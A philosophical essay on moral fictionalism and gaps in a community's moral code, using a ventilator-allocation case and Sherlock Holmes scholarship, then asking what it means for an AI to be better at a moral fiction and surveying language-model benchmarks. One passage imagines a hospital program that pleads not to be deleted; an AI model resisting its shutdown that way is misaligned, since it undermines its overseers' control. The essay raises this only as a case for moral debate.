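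The community could keep only one of the equivalences. If it keeps the one for "wrong" and defines "permissible" as "not wrong", every silence becomes a permission, and the doctor may either move the ventilator or leave it. If it keeps the one for "permissible" and defines "wrong" as "not permissible", every silence becomes a prohibition, and the doctor acts wrongly whatever she does. Nolan notices a similar split in the modal case. If we deny both sides of the equivalence for "possibly", it follows that κ objects are not possible. But by the matching equivalence for "necessarily", it is not necessary that there are no κ objects. Logicians normally treat "not possibly" and "necessarily not" as equivalent, so this is also a problem.

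M's principles don't imply that silence means permission or that it means prohibition, and neither is a good general policy. If silence meant permission, a doctor could sell her patients' records to a newspaper, because M contains nothing about privacy. M also contains nothing about telephones, so the first doctor to give advice over the telephone would have acted wrongly if silence meant prohibition.

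### Repairs

Rosen suggested that when the fiction does not settle a claim about worlds, the matching claim about what is possible is neither true nor false. He kept his equivalences, so he concluded that "according to the fiction, some world contains κ objects" also has no truth value. Nolan objects that this claim is plainly false, just as it is false that, according to *American Psycho*, Patrick Bateman's favourite colour is blue. He prefers to restrict the equivalence. Applied to M, the restricted version is that an act is wrong if and only if it is wrong according to M, unless M is silent, in which case the claim that the act is wrong is neither true nor false. The doctor can then no longer infer "this is not wrong" from "M does not contain the verdict that this is wrong".

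Skiba and Woodward report the complaint that this repair is ad hoc, since the modal fictionalist's only reason to believe in such gaps is that they save her theory. A moral fictionalist has a better reason, because she already thinks of moral talk as a game with rules, and many games have positions that the rules don't cover. For example, nobody is right or wrong about the fallen log in the children's game with the stumps.

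Both versions have a logical drawback, since "Either moving the ventilator is wrong or it isn't" remains true although neither half is true. They also conflict with the view, held by some philosophers, that to call a claim true is just to make the claim, so that "it is true that lying is wrong" adds nothing to "lying is wrong". On this view, if it is not true that moving the ventilator is wrong, then it is not wrong. The claim that it is wrong is then false, which contradicts the assumption that it was neither true nor false. Gamester uses this argument to show that philosophers who hold this view of truth can't treat borderline moral claims as neither true nor false. The argument applies equally to a fictionalist who holds it, so she needs a more substantial notion of truth.

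Richard Woodward's 2012 solution denies that the fiction is silent. As Skiba and Woodward describe it, he takes "in the fiction, P" to mean that P would have been true if the fiction had been true. He then appeals to conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and C, either C would have been true if A had been, or C would not have been true if A had been. If that is right, premises 1 and 2 of Rosen's argument can't both be true.

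The principle is controversial. Suppose nobody tossed a certain fair coin. On Lewis's theory of conditionals, it is not true that the coin would have landed heads if tossed, and not true that it wouldn't have. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, one of these claims is true, but it is indeterminate which. In *An argument for conditional excluded middle* (2006), a blog post that followed a conversation with Woodward, Williams proposed using Stalnaker's idea to answer Rosen. He pointed out that "p or q" can be determinately true even though it is indeterminate whether p is true and whether q is true. So we can refuse to accept either claim about the fiction without contradicting ourselves, because we are not denying both.

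If Woodward's repair were applied to M, one of the two verdicts in the ventilator case would be true in M, but it would be indeterminate which. The single-world theory also implies that one of them is true in M, but on that theory there is a fact about which one, though nobody can know it. Woodward's repair preserves ordinary logic and the equivalences, but it gives the doctor no more guidance than if M were silent.

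A fourth repair completes the story with facts from outside it. The modal fictionalist believes there are real facts about what is possible. If there could have been κ objects, she can add a world containing κ objects to the story, and if there couldn't, she can add that no world contains κ objects. This works for what Rosen called timid fictionalists, who let the facts about possibility determine the fiction. Strong fictionalists, who want the fiction to explain those facts, would be arguing in a circle. Moral error theorists can't be timid, because they believe there are no moral facts with which to complete M.

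In *Fictionalism and the incompleteness problem*, Skiba (2017) considers whether Rosen's problem also affects other fictionalisms. Philosophers had suggested that it affects fictionalism about composite objects, such as tables, and fictionalism about numbers, since a mathematical theory can be silent on some claims. Skiba thinks these views would be in special danger if the problem did affect them, because they can't copy the modal fictionalist's best response. But he argues that the reasons for thinking it affects them are mistaken, and that wherever the problem does arise, a response like the modal fictionalist's is available.

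If he is right, there is some reason to think that error theory lacks the features that cause the problem. The modal fictionalist connects a story about worlds to what she regards as real facts about possibility, and the contradiction is about those facts. The error theorist recognises no real facts about wrongness for M to contradict. When a content fictionalist says that an act is wrong, she means only that it is wrong in M. By "not wrong", she may then mean either that M doesn't contain the verdict that the act is wrong, or that M contains the verdict that it isn't. On the first reading, "moving the ventilator is not wrong, and it is not permissible either" means only that M is silent. According to Skiba and Woodward, Skiba similarly suggests that the apparent contradiction in the modal case expresses only the consistent claim that the fiction contains neither answer.

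This removes the contradiction, but people would have trouble talking this way. In the discussion below his post, Williams doubts a related proposal because it seems to predict that "not p, and not not p" has an acceptable reading, and he can't hear one. A nurse told that moving the ventilator is neither wrong nor permissible will probably think the speaker is confused. It would be clearer to tell her that the community has no rule for this case.

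### Joyce's version of the problem

In the same discussion, the philosopher Carrie Jenkins pointed out that the contradiction depends on both the silence and the equivalence, so a fictionalist could reject the equivalence. Williams agreed that the equivalence would look crazy to an error theorist. It isn't part of Joyce's view, since he thinks that torture is not wrong even though it is wrong in the moral fiction.

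For Joyce, a moral remark can still be a correct move in the pretence, just as, in Skiba and Woodward's example, it is correct to say that some elves are nimble in a conversation about *The Lord of the Rings*. Applied to M, this standard makes neither "she may move the ventilator" nor "she may not" a correct thing to say. This is not a contradiction, because two remarks can both be inappropriate.

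The fiction's silence is a practical problem for Joyce. The doctor can decline to say whether she may move the ventilator, but she still has to choose who gets it, because leaving it where it is also decides that. Since no moral thought is correct in this case, she has to deliberate without the help that Joyce expected from morality, even though she may be tired or fond of one of the patients.

M also provides no moral verdict to settle a later dispute over her choice. Suppose she moves the ventilator and the first patient's family demands an inquiry. Within the fiction, they can't correctly say that she wronged him, and she can't correctly reply that she was entitled to do it. People may still be angry with her or sue her, just as Joyce's error theorist David is still sickened by cruelty.

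Joyce can answer that the community should add a rule, since he allows people to recalibrate their principles. This is sensible, but the community should add the rule before the next shortage. A doctor who extends M at the bedside could choose whichever rule suits her, and moral thinking was supposed to protect people from that kind of self-serving reasoning.

### "There is a right answer"

People who argue about hard cases usually assume that there is a right answer. Gamester counts Dworkin among the philosophers who doubt that moral matters can be indeterminate, and M's members may take the same view in their make-believe. Suppose they all overtly accept that there is always a right answer about what a doctor may do with a ventilator. Then there is a right answer in every M-world, but in some M-worlds this doctor may move the machine and in others she may not. So it is true in M that there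 is a right answer, even though M doesn't settle whether she may move the machine.

Two similar sentences come apart here:

- In M, there is an answer that is right.
- There is an answer that, in M, is right.

The members' agreement makes only the first sentence true. The same can happen in stories. Williams and Woodward imagine that the television series *Twin Peaks* had ended after its first season, before viewers learned who killed Laura Palmer. In the story somebody killed her, but on the usual view it would not be true in the story of any particular person that he or she killed her.

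Moral talk can therefore sound as if a case has an answer even when M is silent on it. "One of us must be mistaken" and "we may not have found the answer yet" are both true in M, and "a vote would not settle what is right" may be too. We would not discover the silence by listening to the two doctors argue, because people would say the same things if M contained a verdict that was hard to work out. We would have to step outside the pretence and ask which verdict, if any, follows from what the community accepts.

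This also complicates any attempt to extend M. Someone who says during the argument that there is no right answer says something false in M, like a character in *Twin Peaks* saying that nobody killed Laura. The members therefore have to settle the case outside the story, as authors do. If they decide that the doctor may not move the ventilator, they can return to the pretence and speak as if this had always been so. They will have decided the answer, even though their debate had the same form as an attempt to discover it.

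### When people may fill a gap

On Walton's account of fictional truth, readers should imagine what is true in a story, but the account doesn't cover what they should do about a gap. Williams and Woodward argue that the answer depends on the gap. Conan Doyle never tells us the colour of Moriarty's eyes, and a reader who pictures them as blue does nothing wrong. On their view, *Blade Runner* also leaves open whether Deckard is an artificial human, but a viewer who decides he is one misses the point of the film, because she is supposed to remain uncertain. With some questions, even wondering is out of place. In the cartoon *South Park*, Kenny dies in one episode and is alive in the next, and viewers are not supposed to ask why nobody worships him as a god.

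They explain the difference with Walton's distinction between a work and the games of make-believe people play with it. A claim is true in the work if it is true in every game the work authorises. In some authorised games with the Holmes stories Moriarty's eyes are blue, and in others they are brown, so the reader may choose. No authorised game with *Blade Runner* settles whether Deckard is a replicant.

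The community's purposes are the natural guide to which games M authorises. M contains nothing about visiting a lonely neighbour. One member may make-believe that he has a duty to visit, which helps him motivate himself to go, while another does not. Nobody is worse off, and the community has no reason to object. But if each doctor could fill in her own verdict about ventilators, the first patient's survival would depend on who was on duty, and two doctors on the same shift could each accuse the other of wrongdoing. M would then fail to do what the community wanted from a shared fiction. So the members should not fill this gap individually, though they may fill it together.

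The two cases differ because the ventilator verdict imposes demands on other people. A reader who imagines Moriarty with blue eyes doesn't harm him, and a man who takes on an extra duty to visit his neighbour binds only himself.

Williams and Woodward also offer a theory that needs no separate permission to fill gaps. They suggest that make-believe comes in degrees, as belief does, so we can be more or less confident, within a pretence, that something is so. On their theory, when a person engages with a fiction, her confidence in a claim should equal the claim's probability given the fictive evidence, which is roughly what is true in the fiction. They illustrate this with two imaginary films, *Fair* and *Bias*. Each ends with Villain rolling a die, and Hero will die if it lands on six. The screen fades to black before we see the result. In *Fair* the die is fair, so viewers should have a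 confidence of one in six that Hero dies. In *Bias* it lands on six every other roll, so their confidence should be one half.

Viewers can be certain that *Blade Runner* contains no answer about Deckard and still be torn, while they watch, over whether he is human, so this confidence is not a belief about the film. It is also not a belief about chances within the story, where Deckard either is or isn't human and the chance is therefore zero or one. Similarly, a doctor could be certain that M is silent on the ventilator and still lean, in her moral make-believe, towards thinking that she shouldn't move it. This accounts for why people who know that their rules don't settle a case often go on being unsure. Nolan's repair does not, because on that view a doctor who learned that "moving it is wrong" had no truth value should reject both the claim and its negation.

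How useful these degrees are depends on where they come from. In *Bias*, the film gives the odds, and in the first season of *Twin Peaks*, clues make Laura's father a likelier killer than her schoolmate Audrey. M's community might have something like clues in its earlier decisions. Suppose the duty not to kill has prevailed in most earlier conflicts between M's duties, but those cases differ from this one in ways the members think might matter. That gives the doctor some reason to lean towards leaving the ventilator where it is. If there are no similar decisions, the doctor has no basis for a figure, and if she claims to be 70 per cent confident, she is only describing how she feels.

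Williams and Woodward have to explain why readers may picture Moriarty with blue eyes if they ought to be uncertain about the colour. One of their answers is that such readers only suppose that his eyes are blue, which is less involving than make-believe. If we learned that someone in the story was going to kill all the blue-eyed people, we would not fear for a man whose eyes we had merely pictured as blue. Likewise, the doctor can suppose that withdrawal is killing and work out what would follow, but this probably won't make her feel guilty about withdrawing. Since the moral pretence is meant to influence people partly through feelings such as guilt, filling the gap only by supposition achieves little of what Joyce wanted from morality.

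### New kinds of case

Some cases are hard because the community has argued about them for years, and others because nobody has faced them before. An example of the second kind is what people owe AI systems, if anything. Suppose the hospital plans to delete a program that has talked to patients every night for two years and whose messages now include pleas not to be deleted. Members ask whether deleting it would be killing.

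Some of the uncertainty is about facts. Perhaps nobody knows whether the program has any experiences. If M takes its non-moral facts from the real world, and "killing" in M covers ending the existence of anything that can feel, then M may already contain a verdict that nobody can discover.

Some of the uncertainty would remain even if the members knew all the facts. The hospital could keep a backup and restore the program next month, or run two copies and delete one. The members learned to use the word "killing" for creatures that can't come back, and their past usage doesn't show whether it covers a reversible deletion. M may be silent about this, or it may be indeterminate which rule the members adopted. If they have always used "killing" only for living organisms, and everyone understands it that way, M's ban on killing doesn't cover the program.

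Individuals can fill part of this gap. A patient may make believe that she owes the program a polite goodnight, just as the man with the lonely neighbour may give himself a duty to visit. But her private verdict gives her no claim against the hospital's plan, nor can the manager use his own to answer her objection. Degrees of confidence help less here than in the ventilator case, because the nearest precedents (perhaps about animals or patients under deep anaesthesia) differ from this case in the respects people are arguing about.

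A cautious member might argue that the hospital should keep the program, because destroying something that can suffer would be far worse than paying for a useless computer. The argument is good if the members don't know the facts, since it may be true in M that deletion is killing. It is weaker if they know the facts and M is silent, because M then has no verdict for the hospital to get wrong. Within the pretence, where it is true that there is a right answer, the argument may sound equally strong in both cases. The members can still adopt a cautious rule because they dislike the thought of suffering and the computer is cheap to run, but then they are adding the rule to M.

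## What could it mean for an AI to be better at the moral fiction?

The hospital in the ventilator case consulted an AI system whose makers claim that it judges such cases better than doctors do. If nothing is literally right or wrong, they can't mean that the system is closer to the moral facts. Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, think this leaves little reason to build such a system. If moral facts exist and belong to the natural world, an AI might work like a microscope and reveal facts that people can't see unaided. Otherwise it is more like an automated food critic, whose opinions, however sophisticated, diners can ignore when their own taste differs. Klincewicz and Frank call this the existential problem for an AI built on anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of human minds.

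Two years earlier, in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, Frank and Klincewicz (2016) had asked which assumptions about morality would be easiest to build into a machine that makes moral judgements. They answered that the easiest assumptions are that there are no moral facts for the machine to detect, that its judgements are structured like sentences, and that those judgements need not motivate it to do anything. They thought Joyce's fictionalism came closest to this combination. So the view that makes a moral AI easiest to build may also give people the least reason to want one.

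But a shared fiction is more like cricket than food criticism. People invented the laws of cricket, and no fact of nature makes a batsman out, yet some umpires are better than others, and ball-tracking cameras correct even the good ones. Diners haven't adopted common rules about what tastes good, whereas M's community has adopted rules about killing and scarce treatment. A system could be better than a doctor at knowing those rules and the relevant facts, working out what they imply, recognising the cases they leave open, extending them to those cases, or choosing a better fiction. These abilities are separate, so the makers' claim could be true of one and make no sense for another.

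### Knowing the principles and the facts

An answer about M's principles is correct if it matches what the community adopted, and we can show an error by pointing to the wording or to how members use it. M has only two principles, so there is little to get wrong, but a real hospital's code may run to hundreds of pages. An answer about a patient's prospects is correct if he really has them. One unexpected death doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but if a system gives many patients an 80 per cent chance of survival and half of them die, its forecasts are too optimistic.

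In a footnote, Klincewicz and Frank exempt this ability from their objection, allowing that an AI could supply empirical information that bears on moral decisions, such as the likely consequences of an act. The exemption covers much of M, because according to M a free ventilator should go to whichever patient really has the better chance. If the doctor favours the older of two patients and the system correctly predicts that the younger one is likelier to survive, its prediction also corrects the doctor's moral verdict.

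The adviser in Giubilini and Savulescu's *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017) depends largely on this ability. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of a particular bin end up, and software could find out. The user supplies the moral principles, and the advice takes the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this." Giubilini and Savulescu reject moral relativism, but an error theorist can accept such conditionals because they don't imply that the principles are true. The conditionals also weaken Klincewicz and Frank's claim that users would have no reason to prefer an anti-realist AI's advice to their own intuitions. A woman who wants her cup recycled but trusts her hunch about the bin over the software's advice is failing by her own standard.

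Gaps in M don't affect this ability, because the facts of one case don't depend on whether M settles another, but better forecasts don't close the gaps.

### Drawing out consequences

A claim about what M implies is correct if it is true in M, given M's principles, the background facts and the community's principle of generation. One way to show an error is to find a faulty step in the reasoning. Admirers of Sherlock Holmes have done this for over a century in a game that began with a mock-scholarly essay, *Studies in the Literature of Sherlock Holmes* (Knox 1912). Knox treated the stories as the real memoirs of Dr Watson and examined them as critics of his day examined the Gospels. One of his invented professors argues that *The Hound of the Baskervilles* must be a forgery, because in it *The Times* prints a leading article on free trade, which it would not have done before 1903. Knox answers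 that a character in the book expects his lawsuit to be known as "Frankland versus Regina". "Regina" means the Queen, and a king succeeded Queen Victoria in 1901, so the story must take place before then. Anyone can check this inference, although Conan Doyle never drew it.

Another way to show an error is to find two answers that can't both be true in M. Klincewicz and Frank describe an experiment in which people choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the first programme will save 200 people, they prefer it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When told that 400 people will die under the first programme, they prefer the gamble, although the programmes are the same. Klincewicz and Frank think that an anti-realist may not mind such biases, since without moral facts there is little discernible difference between a moral belief and a moral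 bias.

The difference returns if the fiction is shared. Unless M contains a conflict, it can't require a programme under one description and forbid it under another. Someone who gives both verdicts is therefore wrong about M at least once, even if we don't know which verdict is wrong. A system that ignored the wording would avoid this mistake, but it might still be consistently wrong, for instance if its makers had trained it to favour insured patients.

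Frank and Klincewicz think an anti-realist can only expect an AI to imitate what people do when they form moral judgements, as a weather model imitates the weather. A faithful imitation would copy the framing effect too. But members of M's community accept principles and ways of reasoning as well as particular verdicts, and these may imply verdicts that no member has noticed. A system that reasoned from what the community accepts could therefore do better than an imitation. To check that it was reasoning from M and not repeating familiar answers, we could tell it that the community now gives scarce treatment to whoever arrives first, and see whether its verdicts on available ventilators change.

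The cases are harder when the members don't like what follows. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine someone who wants to help others as effectively and impartially as possible and learns from the software that she should give most of her income to charity. She may decide to give a third, or to adopt a less demanding principle. They count this as a benefit because the advice has made her think about what she really accepts.

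Similarly, a system might point out that M's second principle gives the last ventilator to a convicted murderer when a much-loved nurse has slightly worse prospects. If M works as Lewis's analyses suggest, this verdict is true in M even if the members dislike it, and adding an exception for nurses would change the fiction. But on Badura and Berto's account, what follows from a story depends partly on what its readers find plausible, so a conclusion that nearly everyone refuses to draw may never have been true in M. A system that can work through long arguments can therefore tell the community many things about its own fiction if the community holds itself to logic, but otherwise a long, valid argument may prove little about M. Either way, the system could help with short inferences like the one about the free ventilator.

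### A hundred cases

Suppose that we take 100 cases from the hospital's records and that M settles 70 of them. A doctor gives the correct verdict on 63 of the 70, and the AI system on 69. Let *d* be the share of cases that M settles, here 0.7, and *h* the doctor's accuracy on those cases, here 63/70, or 0.9. The system can beat her only on settled cases that she gets wrong. As a share of all the cases, its greatest possible lead on verdicts is therefore:

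d(1 − h) = 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

This system gets six more cases right than she does, and even an infallible system would get only seven more. On the other 30 cases, the only thing to get right is that M gives no verdict.

The system's maximum lead depends heavily on how many cases M settles and how many of those the doctor gets right. If she were so exhausted that she got only half of the settled cases right, the system could gain up to 35. If M settled only 20 of the 100 cases and she got 90 per cent of those right, it could gain at most two. The lead can therefore be large where people often misapply a detailed code, but it must be small where the code settles few cases and people apply it well. The single-world theory, on which every precise question about a story has an answer, doesn't raise the maximum. If the 30 cases that M leaves open in the original example have answers that nobody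 can discover, the doctor and the system can only guess. With two possible verdicts in each case, they can each expect to get about 15 right, so the system's expected lead is still six.

Comparing the system with a single doctor also flatters it. Klincewicz and Frank remark that if a moral AI only replicated human moral psychology, consulting more people, all equally fallible, would do just as well. We can estimate how much consultation would achieve. Suppose that three doctors are each right on 90 per cent of the settled cases, that their mistakes are independent, and that each case has two possible verdicts. A majority vote is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

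0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

That is about 68 of the 70 settled cases, so the system's lead falls from six cases to one.

The objection is weaker if the doctors tend to make the same mistakes. They may have trained at the same hospital, a misleading description can mislead all three, and voting can't make up for a scan that none of them has seen. If the system has an advantage over a committee, it is likely to come from avoiding shared errors of this kind. The system can also answer when the committee is unavailable, which is a reason to use it but not a reason to think its judgement is better.

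### Recognising silence

The correct answer on the 30 silent cases is that M contains no verdict. We can refute the claim that M is silent on a case by deriving a verdict from what the community accepts. To support the claim, we can describe two ways of filling out M that respect everything the members accept but lead to opposite verdicts, as in the case of the occupied ventilator. This support is less secure than a derivation, because someone may have overlooked a principle or an old decision that rules out one of the two ways. A system that had read every record would be less likely to overlook it.

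This ability would be useless if M were complete, and it matters more when M leaves more open. People probably aren't very good at it. In their moral make-believe, every question has a right answer, so a doctor who can't find one is likely to think she hasn't looked hard enough. Holmes scholars are tempted to think the same. Donley (2017), in *Early Sherlockian scholarship*, describes a chronology of Holmes's cases that the archaeologist H. W. Bell published in 1932. In an appendix, Bell listed the cases he couldn't date and hoped other students would succeed. This is the right attitude for a player who pretends the cases really happened, but outside the pretence, some of them may have no date.

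Suppose that the doctor recognises 12 of the 30 silent cases and gives verdicts on the rest, while the system recognises 24.

| | Doctor | System |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on the 70 settled cases | 63 | 69 |
| Silent cases recognised out of 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Correct answers out of 100 | 75 | 93 |

If *k* is the share of silent cases that the doctor recognises, here 0.4, the system's greatest possible lead is now:

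d(1 − h) + (1 − d)(1 − k) = 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25

On these figures, a system could improve on the doctor more by noticing what M leaves open than by applying M more accurately. It can't do this by treating M as silent on every awkward case, because it would then get the settled ones wrong. If it is indeterminate whether enough members accept a rule for it to be part of M, then it may also be indeterminate whether M is silent, and no amount of skill would settle that.

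Klincewicz and Frank think anti-realism is the safer assumption for engineers, partly because an anti-realist adviser never claims to state moral facts and so can't get them wrong. But an adviser on M can be wrong about M. If the system told the doctor that M requires her to move the occupied ventilator, she might disconnect the first patient because of a rule nobody had adopted. It would be more useful to tell her that M contains no verdict because of the dispute over "killing" and the missing ranking of the two duties.

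### Extending the fiction

Once the doctor knows that M is silent, she may ask the system what the rule should be. The best argument that answering her takes skill is that some answers are plainly worse than others. Compare two proposals:

- A doctor may move a ventilator if the first patient has no realistic chance of leaving the hospital and another patient has a good one.
- A doctor may move a ventilator on Tuesdays.

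Neither contradicts M, but only the first relates to why the members adopted M's principles, and they could adapt it to dialysis machines. Dworkin's chain novelist has a similar constraint, since a new chapter has to fit the earlier ones. An AI that remembered every past decision could notice when a draft rule condemned something everyone had approved, and it might predict which rules people couldn't take seriously.

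An analogy from Lu's *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) strengthens the argument. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers credited its extensive search and the evaluation functions that people had written for it. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, found strategies that professionals then studied and adopted. Lu thinks that if an AI responded to new moral cases in ways that people could learn from, and developed principles that nobody had given it, we might reasonably credit it with an ethics of its own. Someone who took this view of M could treat the community's adoption of the system's rules as evidence that the system had understood more than its members did.

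But Go's rules for deciding the winner are in place before anyone plays, so a surprising move can be good even if no one ever copies it. When the system proposes a rule about ventilators, the community has no scoring rules to apply. Its members can reject a rule that fits badly, but if several fit equally well, none of them is true in M until the members accept it, so their acceptance doesn't confirm that the system had found an answer M already contained.

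We have to mark each answer against the fiction as it stood when the answer was given, or the system will look better than it is. Suppose that after the test the community adopts the system's verdicts on 20 of the 30 silent cases, so that M now settles 90. If we mark the old answers against the new M, the system has 89 right, and a doctor who happened to agree with it on half of the 20 has 73. The system's lead has grown from six cases to 16, although neither of them has improved.

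The members may adopt the system's rule without noticing. If doctors always follow its advice, and everyone knows they do, the rule could become part of M without a meeting. Klincewicz and Frank warn that a moral AI may entrench the values of the time and place in which it is built, or the quirks of its designers. This is most likely to go unnoticed in silent cases.

Declining to answer doesn't always avoid the problem. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that their adviser should have basic filters, for example to stop it from advising people to kill. They admit that killing is sometimes acceptable but expect such cases to be very rare. In intensive care, the programmers would first have to decide whether withdrawing a ventilator counts as killing, a question on which M's members disagree.

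### A test on Sherlock Holmes

Holmes scholars have been extending a fiction since 1902, when Frank Sidgwick wrote an open letter to Dr Watson complaining about the dates in his accounts. Donley describes how they argue over missing or contradictory details, such as the number of Watson's wives. Many of them know the text extremely well, so their record gives some idea of what expertise can achieve where an author left things open.

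Watson's first name is John, but in one story his wife calls him James. Knox and his brothers wrote to Conan Doyle, who answered that it was an error, but the players went on looking for an explanation. Catholic Book Reviews Monthly (2026) reports two. On one theory, Mrs Watson let slip the name of her secret lover, Professor James Moriarty. The other comes from the novelist Dorothy L. Sayers. The stories give only the initial of Watson's middle name, H, and Sayers suggested that it stood for Hamish, a Scottish form of James, and that his wife was using the English version.

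More players accept Sayers's theory, and they are right to prefer it. It explains both the initial and the slip, and it doesn't require a love affair that nothing else in the stories suggests. Finding it took skill, and a well-read AI might find other theories as good.

Yet the way her theory became established looks like authorship. Catholic Book Reviews Monthly calls "John Hamish Watson" the doctor's official full name, although Conan Doyle never wrote it. Donley gives two more conjectures that can permanently change how people see a character. One is that Mrs Hudson's first name is Martha, and the other is that Watson grew up in Australia. An old servant called Martha appears in a late story, and Watson once mentions a hillside near Ballarat. But Martha may be somebody else, and Watson may only have visited Ballarat as a young man. The text makes these conjectures possible, and the players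 established them by repeating them.

Where the players disagree, their expertise has not settled the question. A writer in The Spectator Australia calls the dispute over whether Holmes attended Oxford or Cambridge "never-settled", then sides with Oxford against Sayers. A contributor to The Lamp, writing as a player, complains that some scholars credit Watson with as many as seven wives. He also insists that Watson had two wounds, to explain why his wound moves between his shoulder and his leg. This fits the text at least as well as supposing that Watson made a mistake, and nothing else in the stories could show which explanation is right.

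The players also have rules besides fit with the stories. I Hear of Sherlock Everywhere (2024) quotes Sayers's demand that people play the game as solemnly as a county cricket match, because any touch of burlesque spoils it. A theory that Holmes came from Mars might be compatible with every sentence Conan Doyle wrote and still be a bad move. We can show that a player has made an error in this game because the community has a standard for judging contributions.

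So extending a fiction involves two different things, skill and authorship. A skilled drafter may write an excellent bill, but it isn't law until parliament passes it. Similarly, the system might be the best drafter the hospital has ever had, but in the ventilator case the members would still have to accept its draft. A doctor who acted on the draft before then could not defend herself by saying that M allowed it.

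The system could predict, rightly or wrongly, what the members would accept after a long and well-informed discussion. But this prediction is about the members. It becomes a claim about M only if the community has also adopted the rule that whatever they would agree to after such a discussion already holds in M. A community could adopt that rule, and M would then settle more cases, but some discussions would end without agreement.

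The game also needs less agreement than morality does. *The scholarly rebellion of the early Baker Street Irregulars* describes how one society of players created journals, conferences and credentials modelled on those of academia. A journal can publish rival theories about Oxford and Cambridge for decades, and its readers will enjoy them. But a hospital needs one rule for allocating ventilators before the next shortage, so it needs a procedure, such as a vote or a committee, to end the argument.

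### Choosing a better fiction

Finally, the system might recommend that the community replace M. If "better" means more useful, as it does for Joyce and Jaquet, the recommendation is correct if people would do better under the new code. We could find errors by comparing hospitals that adopt different rules, though this would be hard to do for a whole moral code. M's gaps don't limit this ability, because the recommendation depends on the effects of accepting M, and leaving some cases open may be one of M's advantages.

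Klincewicz and Frank's existential problem doesn't apply here. They say in another footnote that an anti-realist can compare moral theories only on practical, non-moral grounds, and this system would make its recommendation on those grounds. Lu likewise notes that an error theorist can engage in moral reflection by examining what a moral practice does, such as whether it promotes cooperation. An AI that could predict how a rule would affect survival and trust in doctors would be worth having even if nothing is right or wrong. Most of its skill would be in medicine and social science.

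Lu claims that a superintelligent AI, meaning one that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks, would surpass people in moral reasoning. Lu's reasons are that it could remove biases from its judgements, represent many moral theories at once and simulate outcomes thoroughly enough to find the best action overall. If error theory is true, the first two abilities would help it work out what follows from whatever moral fiction people gave it. To find the best action overall, it would also need a measure of what is best.

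Suppose the system correctly predicts what would happen if doctors could reassign ventilators already in use. Ten more patients would survive each year, and 2,000 people would put off going to hospital out of fear, though none of them would die as a result. The members may accept every figure and still disagree about whether to adopt the rule, because some care more about the ten lives and others more about the fear. A better forecast would not settle that disagreement. If they agree on how much fear they would accept for each life saved, the system can work out which rule meets their standard, and it may do so far more reliably than any of them. Lenman's objection applies to that agreement, since somebody has to decide whose fear counts and how much. The system could propose a weighting, but the members would have to adopt it, as with the ventilator rule.

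## Do tests of language models measure skill at a moral fiction?

The makers of the hospital's AI system might offer test results as evidence for their claim. Researchers have often tested language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on stories and on moral dilemmas, but no published study seems to test one on a moral fiction. Such a study would give the model a body of moral principles, ask which verdicts are true according to them, and mark its answers against a key that also lists the cases the principles don't settle. The closest studies cover parts of this. Most of them used models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer systems can do, but their designs still show which abilities such tests can measure.

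### Working out what a story implies

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses two comprehension tests about things a text leaves unstated. In XStoryCloze, a model picks the coherent ending of a four-sentence story, and in CosmosQA, it answers questions about unstated causes, effects and facts in personal blog posts. Both require the ability to infer consequences, but a model can often answer from general knowledge because the stories are about ordinary life.

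In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) set a task that depends more on a story's own facts. They borrowed Lewis's notion of truth in a story and defined a continuity error as a claim that we can infer is false from the rest of the story and readers' background beliefs. To create these errors, they took a fact from the first act of an old tale, had a language model rewrite the tale with that fact reversed, and joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts. At least three people checked each result. The tested models then had to decide whether a story contained an error.

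Half of the 414 stories did, so guessing would score 0.50. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.76, the same score as nine English students on a sample of 50 stories. Several models did little better than chance, and on stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words the best score fell to 0.61. The models sometimes mistook magic in a fairy tale for a logical error, in effect importing a real-world fact that the story excludes. A system with the same tendency might reject a verdict that follows from M because it clashes with ordinary morality.

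Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, measured how much prior knowledge interferes with reasoning by giving 11 models logical problems, some of which contradicted known facts, and telling them to reason only from the premises. The models were right 72 per cent of the time when the problem fitted the facts and 58 per cent when it didn't. The gap was small for simple patterns, such as "if A then B; A; so B", but exceeded 30 percentage points for some that involve negation. Asking the models first whether the conclusion was believable halved the average gap to seven points, so part of the weakness was a failure to keep the premises separate from prior knowledge. A hospital that used a model to apply an unusual code would run into this weakness, especially if the code contained many exceptions.

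Length matters too. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) ran story simulations of 20 steps and recorded when each model first contradicted itself. For a group of frontier models, only 43.9 per cent of the first contradictions found by step 20 had appeared by step 10. A test on M's two principles would therefore be weak evidence of a model's skill with a code of several hundred pages.

To test whether a model recognises that a story is silent on a question, we need a third answer besides "true" and "false". *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark about the beliefs of characters in short stories, has one. In a story about Rebecca's coming birthday, it labels the claim that her father can buy her a dog "Unknown". But the same label could cover both a fact that the story hasn't yet revealed and a question that has no answer in the story. A doctor deciding whether to order another scan would need to know which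 it was, because more information could help only in the first case.

### Where people agree and where they divide

Tests of moral judgement often compare a model's verdicts with those of ordinary people. Nino Scherrer and colleagues published the MoralChoice benchmark in 2023. It draws on ten rules of common morality and compares models' certainty in scenarios of low and high ambiguity, according to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). More recent studies have looked at what models do when people disagree.

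Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) ran the closest of these tests to the ventilator case in *Who Gets the Kidney?*. They asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and compared the answers with people's answers in earlier experiments. When one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90 per cent of people usually chose that patient, and so did the models. When considerations conflicted, most models often preferred a patient whom most people did not. For example, they gave more weight to expected years of life and less to time on the waiting list than people did.

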